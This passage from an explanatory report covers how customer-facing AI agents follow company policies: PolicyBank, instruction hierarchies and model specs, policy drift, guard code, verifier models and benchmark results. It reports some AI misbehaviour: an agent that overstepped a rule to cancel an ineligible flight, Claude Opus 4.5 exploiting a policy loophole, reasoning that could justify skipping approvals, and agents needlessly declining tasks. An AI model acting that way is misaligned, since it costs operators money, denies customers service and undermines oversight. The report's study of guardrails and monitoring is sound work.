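The researchers tested this on 30 new tasks that had the same gaps but different customers or extra complications. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results on the airline tasks.

| Set-up | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| PolicyBank, testers only mark right or wrong | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| PolicyBank, testers also explain | 0.74 | 0.48 |
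| Clarifications written by people | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The score was 0.01 with the written policy and 0.90 with the human clarifications. PolicyBank scored 0.74, closing 82% of that gap, but it closed only 55% on pass^4. It needed the testers' explanations, because marks alone didn't give the second model enough information to work out which clause was at fault.

The expected behaviour in these tests comes from τ-bench's answer keys. Cuadron and colleagues treated some of the same cases, including exchanging an item for itself, as errors in the benchmark. The results therefore show that an agent can learn the behaviour its testers expect, but not that this behaviour is correct.

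Letting a model reinterpret rules is also risky. In one series of airline tasks, a tester's correction led PolicyBank to read the insurance rule more broadly. The agent then handled similar cases correctly, but it also cancelled a flight for a customer who wasn't eligible. After another correction, PolicyBank distinguished unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. This distinction is hard to draw because one of the new tasks expects the agent to accept "change of plans" as a reason. With real customers, the airline would have paid for every wrong cancellation until someone noticed.

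A model may also interpret a policy in a way that nobody wants. Borkakoty and colleagues mention an airline task in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the policy to reach a result its writers hadn't intended. And an agent that acts on what it thinks the company "really" wants, rather than on the text, can easily justify skipping an approval.

PolicyBank assumes that the testers are trustworthy, and Choi and colleagues leave mistaken or malicious feedback to future work. It would be safer if the agent proposed each change and the policy's owner approved it and added it to the document. Otherwise the agent's memory will come to differ from the written policy, and employees who read the policy will give customers different answers from the agent.

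### Requests that go against the policy

Even when the policy is clear, a customer may ask for something that conflicts with it, and the model needs to know whose instructions take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's system message above the user's messages, and both above text from tools, such as web pages and files. They trained a model on examples in which lower-ranked text conflicted with higher-ranked instructions, so that it learned to ignore the conflicting text but still follow compatible requests.

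OpenAI later built a similar ranking into its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) ranks the company's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. The Spec came to define five levels of authority, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*.

- Root rules, which nobody can override
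- System rules, which OpenAI sets through system messages
- Developer instructions
- User instructions
- Guidelines, which are defaults that other instructions can change

An operator's policy normally counts as developer instructions. It can narrow what the model does for customers, and a customer can't cancel it by asking, but it can't override OpenAI's root rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to principles such as giving people easy access to safety-critical information. It encourages developers to follow these principles but doesn't require them to, as long as they keep to OpenAI's usage policies.

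OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 and reorganized it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model within the developer's, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This gives a model more freedom to fill gaps in an operator's policy sensibly, but also more opportunity to misread the policy.

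OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec and said it was exploring new training methods, the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the revised version similar to the old Spec in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

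Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets out comparable rules. Operators can restrict Claude to certain topics, give it a different name and personality, and change many of its defaults, without explaining why if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. But they can't turn it against users' basic interests. By default, whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk, and not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. For example, a shop could stop its chatbot from discussing rival stores, but couldn't have it claim to be human when a customer sincerely asks.

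These rankings depend on how an instruction reaches the model, not on the sender's position in the company. An agent for HR staff may receive a vice president's order as a user message or in an email it opens with a tool, and neither channel shows whether the vice president is allowed to authorize a dismissal. If the agent finds the handbook itself among the company's files, as in HANDBOOK.md, the handbook arrives as tool output, which ranks lowest in the 2024 hierarchy. An operator should therefore state in the system message that the handbook is binding, that requests don't override it, and who can approve exceptions.

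## What happens after the policy is updated?

An agent can keep applying the old version of a policy after the operator revises it. This is one form of policy drift, in which an agent's behaviour departs from the current version. The old rule may remain in the model's weights, or in files, retrieval stores and the agent's own memory. Drift can also start when the operator switches to a new model that applies the same policy differently.

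Suppose a customer of the invented shop wants to return working headphones that cost $180, 18 days after buying them. Under version 1 of the policy, the agent should refuse because R2 allows only 14 days for electronics. Version 2 allows 21 days but requires a manager's approval for refunds over $150, so the agent should accept the return and hold the refund until a manager approves it. An agent that still follows version 1 wrongly refuses the return, while one that has picked up only the new time limit pays the refund without approval.

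### Old rules in the weights

An operator that has trained a policy into a model can retrain the model after each revision, or put the new rules in the prompt and hope they override the old ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the second option on Qwen3-32B after training it on nested rules with CAP-CPT and worked examples. The table shows the best success rate across all training set sizes.

| Policy the agent had to follow | Untrained model, policy in the prompt | SFT alone | CAP-CPT, then SFT |
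|---|---|---|---|
| The original policy | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| The original, partly overridden | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| A complete replacement | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Before training, the model could read a policy of this kind and complete about half the tasks. After training, it had almost lost that ability. An ordinary test such as IFEval would not have revealed the loss, because the model scored 0.44 before training and 0.43 after CAP-CPT and the largest set of worked examples.

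More worked examples raised success on partial overrides from 0.09 to 0.25 but didn't help with replacements. This is probably because most of the learned rules still apply after a partial override. Each figure comes from a single run. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect training on changed policies to help, but didn't try it.

TriMPI, which adds reinforcement learning, performed better. Wang, Liu and colleagues changed some conditions in the decision trees and some rules for using tools, then put the changed rules in the prompt. They also tried putting the original policy back. The table shows percentage scores for the GRPO version of TriMPI.

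| Set-up | Decision tree, text only | Decision tree with images | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, changed rules in the prompt | 13.2 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| TriMPI, original policy, no text in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 81.1 |
| TriMPI, changed rules in the prompt | 48.7 | 82.7 | 63.0 |
| TriMPI, original policy back in the prompt | 35.2 | 69.9 | 66.8 |

The trained model followed changed rules far better than the untrained one, which could hardly use a policy at all, but it still lost 17 or 18 points on two of the three tests. More surprisingly, the original text lowered all three scores (last row), even though it contradicts nothing in the weights. A conflict between old and new rules therefore can't fully explain the losses. The later stages of training corrected only the answers that the model gives without the policy, which may have weakened its ability to work from the text.

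### When the original text returns

Wang, Chen and colleagues studied this loss directly. They trained models by context distillation, using the version in which the student writes the answers, then gave the student the teacher's instructions and tested it again. Their 14 combinations of model and task covered medical questions, harmful posts, two puzzle games and mathematics. In eight of them, the instructions lowered accuracy and overturned many answers that had been right, which the researchers measured as

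harm = P(wrong with the text | right without it)

Llama 3.2 3B answered 74.8% of the medical questions correctly without the instructions and 65.3% with them, and its harm rate was 15.7%. The model always picked its most probable next token on this task, so random variation in its answers doesn't explain the drop. Its harm rate reached 41.2% in one of the games, but the model chose its moves there partly at random and played each game once, so it would have lost some of those games anyway.

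Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the quantity that training reduces:

L = L_distill + β · KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x, c) )

L_distill is the usual distillation loss, x is the request, c is the text and y is the answer. β sets the weight of the new term and was 0.5 in most experiments. The new term measures how much the student's answers with the text differ from its answers without it. Training keeps the answers without the text fixed and moves the answers with the text towards them. This requires one extra pass through the model per training step.

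For Llama 3.2 3B, the harm rate fell to 1.6% and accuracy with the instructions rose to 75.3%. Harm fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, though each result comes from one training run.

The instructions never changed in these experiments, so any conclusion about policy updates is an inference. A model that does worse with the text it learned from may well do worse with a revised version. The remedy could even make updates harder, because it teaches the model to answer the same way whether or not the text is there. If that habit extended to a revised text, the agent would refuse the headphones even with the 21-day limit in its prompt. Results from one of the games suggest this could happen. The student won 73.4% of games without the hints and 86.5% with them, but after the remedy it won only 70.1% with them.

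### Models that read the new text

A model that reads its policy at the time of use doesn't have the operator's old version in its weights, but it may still judge a case by habit. *PolicyShiftGuard*, released in July 2026, measures this for guard models that judge images. It pairs 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 test cases. For 262 of the images, the right verdict is "pass" under some policies and "block" under others. For example, a medical education site may allow a nude photograph that a family site must block.

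The benchmark's Policy Shift Score groups the cases by image and type of risk, then forms every pair in a group whose correct verdicts differ:

PSS = average over groups of (pairs with both verdicts right / all such pairs)

A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times and scores 0 out of 100, while one that flips a coin for each verdict would score about 25.

| Model | F1 score | Policy Shift Score |
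|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 but almost never got both verdicts in a pair right. An operator that looked only at F1 would choose GuardReasoner, even though it is much worse at following a policy change. People judged 88% to 90% of the cases correctly, so unclear images account for only a small part of the models' errors. Models stronger than the ones tested have come out since.

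PolicyShiftGuard-7B owes part of its lead to training on matched pairs, in which the image stays the same and the policy changes. For each pair, training adds the penalty

max(0, m − (s₁ − s₀))

where s₁ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that blocks the image, s₀ is the same score under the policy that allows it, and m is the gap that the developers want. The penalty disappears once the gap is at least m. Under policies outside the training data, this stage raised the Policy Shift Score from 57.5 to 70.4. Under policies of the kind the model had trained on, it lowered the score from 83.1 to 73.8. When the researchers used the additional data without the pair penalty, the model's F1 score fell to 59.2, from 72.9 before this stage.

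These tests show a guard model one policy at a time. An agent may have several versions within reach.

### Old copies in files and memory

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of updates. A model called the builder uses a fictional company's documents and chats to build a support agent. The documents then change five times, and the builder has to update the agent each time without a list of what changed. The largest company is an airline with more than 10,000 documents, few of which contain rules, and each update changes three to nine rules. Every support agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a program checks its actions and the final records.

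Some agents searched the original documents, while others worked from notes, prompts or a graph of linked facts that the builder revised at each update. For agents that searched the originals, the pass rate was 11 to 13 points lower on tickets about changed rules than on tickets about new ones. For the others, the gap was 3 to 7 points. Every design faced the same tickets, so the difference between designs is informative even if tickets about changed rules are harder. Agents that searched the originals could still find the old rule, which the builder overwrites when revising notes.

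Keeping a few old versions of a rule did little harm. Agents that held three or four passed all 14 attempts at one ticket about a hotel refund. But on airline tickets for which the agent held every rule it needed, the pass rate fell from about 70% to about a third when it also held six or more old versions. Rules that change often may also be harder to apply, so the old versions may not explain the whole drop. Devanathan and colleagues ran each set-up only once.

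Losing a current rule did more damage than keeping an old one, and the two problems can combine. In a test with a fictional software company, the clause naming the team that handles audit log exports was deleted. The agent should have left the team field alone or passed the case to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket. They sent the requests to a team named only in a retired note, marked as no longer applicable, and told the customer they had done so. Operators should therefore move retired text out of the agent's reach, because a label may not be enough.

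Builders could also miss the new text. At one update, Claude Sonnet 5.5 filtered the documents by modification date and overlooked newly added files. Its agent's score dropped sharply.

Old rules can also survive in an agent's own notes. According to *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), current memory systems revise a note only when an incoming message prompts them to. If someone changes a database table without sending a message, a search can still return the outdated note as the best match. For the shop, that note might be "Headphones, day 18: refuse". PolicyBank's memory of testers' corrections could cause the same problem. Choi and colleagues propose using it for urgent changes, such as new regulations, before the operator redeploys the whole system. Once the policy document includes these changes, someone has to check the memory entries against it.

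*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, recommends storing both the old and the current value, each with a date and a record of who had authority to set it. The agent can then tell which value replaced the other. Many systems store plain text without this information.

An agent can find the current version of a policy and still not use it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents cases in which an agent had the current fact in its context but acted on an outdated or incomplete version. Better retrieval can't fix these errors. Language models identified the cases, and human reviewers found fewer than the models did.

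### A new model under the same policy

An operator can also cause drift by switching to a newer model, even if the policy stays the same. The newer model may be better on average and still fail cases that the old one handled correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model upgrades on six benchmarks and looked for a way to predict these failures. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to an answer worked better. No single signal worked everywhere, so an operator can't rely on the new model's confidence to choose which cases to recheck.

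Detailed instructions may make the problem worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) swapped newer models into a system that judges search results and left the prompts unchanged. For nearly all the model families, more of the previously correct judgments became wrong with a prompt based on a detailed rubric than with a simpler prompt. A company policy is more like the rubric, but the study didn't test one.

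Even small losses in accuracy can matter. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), which tested models that are now old, the prompts of a business search product passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. If a model handling refunds lost accuracy at the same rate, a shop with 10,000 requests a month would get 200 to 270 new errors each month.

A model may change while its name stays the same. In a small manual check in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed the model without announcing it, but a model's output also varies from one run to the next, so a single failure is weak evidence.

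*AI Assurance* (2026) advises operators to change one thing at a time, first testing the new model with the existing prompts and revising the prompts only once the results are stable. If the shop adopted version 2 and a new model on the same day, it could not tell which had caused a wrong refusal.

### An update test for the returns policy

Version 2 of the shop's policy should change the agent's decision in two groups of cases. Customers can now return working electronics on days 15 to 21, and refunds over $150 and up to $200 now need approval. Every other decision should stay the same. The shop can test this with a short list of purchases made after version 2 took effect.

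| Case | Version 1 | Version 2 | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working $180 headphones, day 18 | Refuse | Refund with approval | Yes |
| Working $100 headphones, day 18 | Refuse | Refund | Yes |
| $180 coat, day 10 | Refund | Refund with approval | Yes |
| Working $180 headphones, day 25 | Refuse | Refuse | No |
| Working $100 headphones, day 10 | Refund | Refund | No |
| Defective $100 tablet, day 40 | Refund | Refund | No |
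| $250 coat, day 10 | Refund with approval | Refund with approval | No |

The $180 headphones case tests both changes at once. If the agent gets it wrong, the cases with the $100 headphones and the coat help show which change it missed. The defective tablet case checks whether the agent wrongly applies the new 21-day limit to defective items, for which R3 still allows 90 days. The shop should add cases on either side of each limit, such as days 21 and 22 or refunds of $150 and $151. Devanathan and colleagues do the same with flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes. They also write pairs of tickets that open with the same message but have different facts behind them, so an agent that guesses fails at least one of each pair.

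Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent follows an updated policy. If only 5% of returns are in the changed groups, an agent that ignores version 2 can still be right 95% of the time, so the shop needs a separate score for each kind of case.

update score = changed cases right under both versions / all changed cases

regression rate = unchanged cases right before and wrong after / unchanged cases right before

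The first measure applies the idea behind the Policy Shift Score. The second, the regression rate, adapts a formula from Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*. An agent that ignores the update scores 0 on the first measure but has a perfect regression rate of 0. An agent that now allows 21 days for everything, including coats and defective tablets, may do well on the first measure but will have a high regression rate.

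Some apparent regressions happen by chance. If an agent gets each unchanged case right 90% of the time, independently on every attempt, its measured regression rate will be about 10% even if nothing has changed. The shop can estimate this background rate by running the old version twice, and reduce the noise by running each case several times.

Qian and colleagues also argue that testers should apply the same change to agents with different histories. An agent with no stored notes may adapt at once, while one that has saved old procedures may fail at several related tasks. None of the 15 public benchmarks they examined measures how one change spreads through the stored memories, skills and rules of different users. For the shop, this means testing both a fresh agent and a copy of the one that has been working for months.

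Version 2 should specify whether the 21-day limit covers purchases made before the limit took effect. Otherwise, the right answer for those customers is unclear. The test also has to control the date that the agent sees. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) replayed old tasks on an agent that could read the computer's real clock. Old deadlines looked imminent, and a rule about urgent deadlines led the agent to decline the task in 7 of 30 runs.

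### Releasing a new version

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that screens messages to and from Uber's customer-facing agents. The model reads lists of what each agent may and may not do, so the developers can update the policy by editing the lists, without retraining the model. They also tried fine-tuning a classifier, but it became less accurate when an agent's permitted tasks changed, and they would have had to retrain it periodically.

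A change to the lists goes through six steps.

1. The team copies the current lists and edits the copy. The guard model goes on using a fixed snapshot of the old lists.
2. They test the copy on three sets of examples: clear cases that it must always get right, attacks and borderline cases, and samples of real traffic. They keep the examples that prompted the change out of the test.
3. A person reviews the new version.
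4. The new version runs in shadow mode, which means that it judges real messages but its verdicts have no effect. The team looks at where it disagrees with the version in force.
5. It takes effect for a limited share of traffic.
6. If it does well, it takes effect everywhere. If it does worse at any point, the team stops the rollout and keeps or restores the old snapshot.

After a policy change, the new version should disagree with the old one on some cases, so a disagreement in shadow mode isn't necessarily an error. The shop would be worried if no verdict on an 18-day return changed. To measure errors in real traffic, Pal and colleagues have a stronger model judge messages without seeing the guard model's verdicts. Cases where the two models disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, then get an independent review before they count towards the error rates.

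On the developers' own benchmark, one revision of the allowed list cut the share of improper messages that the guard model let through from 9.9% to 4.7%. The model still wrongly blocked about 3.6% of proper messages. The developers chose the changes by studying errors on the same benchmark, so these results may overstate the improvement.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures after any change to the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or the main documents. An update can also make fixed tests outdated. In *Context2Agent Bench*, one update limited the length of each prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 tested their agents without that limit, and the agents then failed because their prompts were too long. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tested with the limit, and its agent resolved nearly every ticket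 at that stage.

There is little evidence from real deployments. Pal and colleagues report that the guard model wrongly blocks under 1% of messages in production and wrongly allows under 2%, but they don't compare the rates before and after updates. None of these studies follows a customer-facing agent's error rate through a series of real policy changes.

### Retiring old rules

Organizations add rules more readily than they remove them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi spent six weeks tracking the instructions for AI agents that maintained one person's files. The instructions grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up removed about a third, but they then grew another 27% in three weeks. A larger study by Chakrabarti, which Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites, found that such files in 1,867 software projects grew by an average of 226% over their lifetimes, and that developers were less likely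 to delete older instructions than newer ones.

Some of these rules exist only because an earlier model made a mistake. To test whether they were still needed, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures, each with and without its later fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks and avoided the original mistake in three of them even without the fix. But only one of those three tested the removal of a written rule, and each condition had three runs. An operator would need far more runs on its own tasks before deleting such a rule. Such tests are cheap, as all 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test it again.

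This kind of test can justify removing a reminder such as "check the newest entry first". It can't justify removing the shop's approval limit (R4), because that rule exists to set what the shop wants, not to correct a weakness in the model. The shop would keep R4 even if every agent asked for approval without being told, and only the policy's owner can drop it.

Outdated statements are harder to deal with because someone has to find them first. They made up 48 of the 118 failures in the six-week record, though two audits on a single day found 35 of them. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched the files for 47 statements known to be outdated, it found about half of them per run, and three runs together found 64%. Across nine runs, three different models never found 12 of the statements. At least 93% of what each run reported was correct, so such an audit is useful for finding outdated statements,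 but it can't show that none remain. Agents also kept leaving outdated counts in the documents until Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a program that compared the counts with the files. A shop could likewise search its files and prompts for "14 days" after every change to R2.

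## Which rules should be checked outside the model?

A check outside the model still works when the model has forgotten a rule, misread it or remembered an old version. Guard code is the strictest kind of check because it always gives the same answer for the same call and records. It suits rules with exact conditions that software can look up, such as a dollar limit or a purchase date. Rules about what a customer said, or about the order of a long procedure, usually need a second model, which is slower and sometimes wrong. Any check can block actions that the policy allows, and in one comparison this made a strong agent much less successful overall.

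### From a policy document to guard code

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM researchers built ToolGuard, which some of them later used to find near-misses. The first two of its three steps happen before the agent is deployed.

1. **Assign rules to tools.** A language model reads the policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools. For each tool, it lists the rules that apply and the passages they come from. It splits compound rules into separate ones and sets aside any that software couldn't check before a call. It also writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that break it. A person can then correct the list.
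2. **Write and test the checks.** A model turns the examples into tests and writes a function for each rule. If a function fails a test, the model revises it until it passes or the attempts run out. The tests use invented records, such as a flight with two seats left when the agent tries to book three.
3. **Run the checks before each call.** Every function for that tool has to approve the call. Otherwise the software blocks it and tells the agent which rule it would break, so the agent can try something else.

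For the invented shop, R4 might become the following check, written here in pseudocode.

```
before refund(order, amount):
    total = amount + refunds_already_paid(order)
    if total > 200:
        approval = find_written_approval(order)
        if approval is missing
           or approval covers less than total
           or its author is not a manager in the staff records:
            block "Refunds over $200 need a manager's written approval."
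    allow
```

To write the code, the shop has to decide whether the limit applies to each refund or to the whole order, which R4 doesn't specify. This version adds up all refunds on an order, so the agent can't avoid the limit by splitting a refund. It also looks up the approval author's job in the staff records, so an approval from a junior employee doesn't count. When version 2 of the policy takes effect, the shop has to change 200 to 150 in both the condition and the message.

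Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard on the 22 τ-bench airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent succeeded in 45.0% of attempts with only the policy in its prompt and in 68.5% with guard code. The number of tasks it got right in all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. Reminding the agent of the policy before each action raised that number only to 6. The reminders produced far more warnings than the guard code, but the agent could ignore them.

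This test left out the 28 tasks in which the customer asks for something permitted, so it couldn't show how often the code blocks legitimate requests.

Turning the policy into code also introduced errors. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages relevant to each tool, and its accuracy fell when the researchers added irrelevant airline rules to the document. GPT-4.1 wrote code that passed 82% of 61 handwritten tests on average when given a correct list of rules, and 75% when given GPT-4o's list. Newer models probably write better code, but operators still need some tests written by people, because a model that misreads a rule is likely to repeat the mistake in its tests. *NOMOS* (2026) also compiles written policies into checks, and it verifies those checks statically, without running them.

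### Four checks on an airline's agent

Guard code matters most when the tools accept forbidden actions. In τ²-bench's airline domain, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even if the policy forbids it. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures in this domain left the database in the wrong state without any error message. They wrote four short checks by hand.

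- The agent can cancel a reservation only if its fare, booking time, insurance and flight status allow it.
- It can't remove bags or charge the wrong price for them.
- It can't change the number of passengers.
- It can change a record only after reading it in the same session.

| Agent and number of attempts | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
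| GPT-4o mini, a further 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The repeat run makes the GPT-4o mini result fairly convincing. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain because nobody repeated it and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The checks also made GPT-4o mini more consistent, raising its pass^5 from 8% to 26%.

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation check. It blocked 161 calls, and according to the benchmark's reference solutions it was right every time. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. An operator should measure each check separately, because a good overall result can hide a check that does more harm than good.

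In one task, the customer lies about the booking to get it cancelled. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. A better reminder of the rule probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent's mistake was to accept the customer's account, not to overlook the rule.

An agent may still fail to find the right action after a check blocks the wrong one. In another task, the same check repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts. Where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, as in τ²-bench's retail domain, the checks were redundant. With them, successful attempts on eight retail tasks fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop could be due to chance, although a bug in one check explains much of it.

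Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the airline's policy and had no separate tasks for a final test. They also didn't try emphasizing the same four rules in the prompt. Their software lets a call through if a check crashes, so a programming error doesn't block customers. For an approval limit like R4, the shop would do better to hold the refund if the check crashes.

### What code can't easily check

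*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the policies in three agent benchmarks and found that simple checks could enforce many of the requirements with little overhead. Once a check enforces a rule, an operator can remove that rule from the prompt so the agent has less to read. But keeping some of these rules in the prompt helps the agent choose the right action on its first try, instead of only after a check blocks the wrong one.

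*PolicyGuard*, a project at the Korean university KAIST, splits τ²-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements. (It is unrelated to PolicyGuardBench and to the contract-checking system also called PolicyGuard.) Software can check 14 of the requirements from the details of the tool call alone. Another 10 require looking something up, such as a customer's membership level, which guard code can do if it has access to the database. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation.

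- **Consent.** A customer can agree by writing "yes", "go ahead" or "sounds good". Code that searches for particular words will miss some of these, and it may accept "yes, but not that flight".
- **Intent.** The airline's insurance covers some reasons for cancelling and not others, and customers explain their reasons in their own words.
- **Tone and judgment.** *interwhen* (2026), which also turns written rules into code, gives "prioritize customer satisfaction" as an example of a guideline that is hard to check.
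- **Order.** Code can easily block every other tool until the agent has verified the customer's identity. It is much harder to follow a branching procedure in which many steps are messages, or actions that customers take on their own phones.

Guard code also runs only when the agent calls a tool, so it can't catch a refund the agent should have issued but didn't, or a false statement like the one Air Canada's chatbot made.

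Operators can avoid some of these problems by redesigning the process. The shop could show each customer a summary of the refund with a "Confirm" button. Clicking it would record the customer's consent in the database, where guard code could check it as easily as a date.

### Using a second model

*PolicyGuard* puts a second model, the verifier, between the agent and any tool that changes records. The verifier reads the full conversation, the policy and a checklist that a language model wrote in advance for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also tells the agent what is missing, for example that the customer hasn't yet seen the price.

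*PolicyGuide*, from the same researchers, intervenes earlier. A language model first turns the policy into a graph of steps and decisions. Each time the customer writes, a verifier locates each of the customer's requests in the graph and gives the agent the next step. Ordinary code stores these positions so the verifier doesn't have to start over each time. If the agent makes a call to change a record before completing the required steps, the software removes the call and the verifier gives new guidance. This happens only once per customer message, so if the agent immediately repeated the forbidden call, the repeat would not be blocked.

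The table shows pass^4 scores. The same kind of model served as agent and verifier in each row.

| Domain and agent | Policy in the prompt only | ToolGuard's guard code | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT 5.4 | 0.460 | 0.520 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.720 | 0.580 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Airline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| Retail, GPT 5.4 | 0.596 | Not tested | 0.605 | 0.614 |
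| Telecom, GPT 5.4 | 0.193 | Not tested | 0.202 | 0.614 |

Guard code made two of the three airline agents worse. Of the 26 tasks that require a permitted change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 in all four attempts without guard code and only 5 with it. The code blocked 71% to 79% of the changes the agents attempted, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%. ToolGuard's original test couldn't have revealed this harm. ToolGuard's design lets checks read the conversation, but the version in this comparison didn't.

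Most of PolicyGuard's gain came from refusing forbidden requests. With all three agents, it was correct in every attempt at the 24 airline tasks that call for a refusal. An experiment with a simpler version, without the checklist, confirmed that the verifier needed the conversation. When the researchers hid the conversation from it, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a permitted change. When they included it, the agent succeeded in 26% of attempts.

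The independent verifier also did better than self-checking. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes using the same policy and checklist, its pass^4 rose from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.58 when a separate copy of the model did the checking.

PolicyGuide's advantage is mostly in telecom, where the order of steps matters most. More than half of the telecom policy's 50 requirements concern order, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for the shop. For example, an agent may have to tell a customer to reset a phone's network settings, then restart the phone, then check whether it can send a picture. None of these steps changes the company's records, so PolicyGuard never runs.

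The graph helped more when a verifier used it to guide the agent than when the agent had it in its prompt. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, pass^4 was 0.25 with no help, 0.33 with the graph in the agent's prompt, 0.35 when a verifier guided the agent from the original policy text, and 0.68 when the verifier used the graph. With PolicyGuide, 56% of runs both succeeded and completed the required steps in the right order, compared with 18% for the unaided agent and 13% with PolicyGuard.

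The telecom result probably overstates what a current operator would gain. GPT 5.4 did badly on these tasks without help, whereas the best agents in developers' own tests score near 98% on single attempts. In retail, where the policy has few ordered steps, the differences between the three systems could be due to chance.

### Errors, delay and cost

A verifier can also block legitimate actions. In one airline task, a Gemini verifier blocked a change after the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", because the reply wasn't simply "yes". In another, it told the agent to offer insurance again to a customer who had already declined it. The agent passed both tasks in all four attempts without the verifier, but in only one or two of the four with it.

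Other errors come from the checklist. When the researchers compared it with the airline's policy, it covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, 8 partly and 1 not at all. It also listed three free bags for some customers who get four under the policy. The verifier also reads the original policy, so it might catch this mistake. Guard code with the wrong number would charge every affected customer for a bag that should be free.

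Guard code runs without model calls, so it adds little delay or cost. On airline tasks with GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard added about 13 seconds and one cent per task. PolicyGuide added almost three minutes and 40 cents, because its verifier writes a detailed assessment after every customer message. A three-minute delay spread over a conversation might be acceptable for a complicated repair but not for a simple refund. Using a smaller model as PolicyGuard's verifier removed nearly all the delay but cut the gain in pass^4 from 12 points to 6.

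### Forecasting what an action will do

Some guardrails use a model to predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it, which could help catch harm that appears only several steps later. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with four agents on office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The agent either received the forecast as optional advice or had to revise any action that the forecast marked as unsafe.

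The forecasts had mixed effects when used as advice. On the digital workflows, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score fell from 76.8 to 73.4 out of 100, while GPT-5.6-Terra's rose from 72.5 to 75.1. When the forecasts could block actions, all four agents' safety scores rose on the digital workflows, but GLM-5.3-Flash's task completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. On the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for only one of the four agents. Blocking also multiplied token use per task by about 6.3 on the digital workflows and 3.2 on the household tasks.

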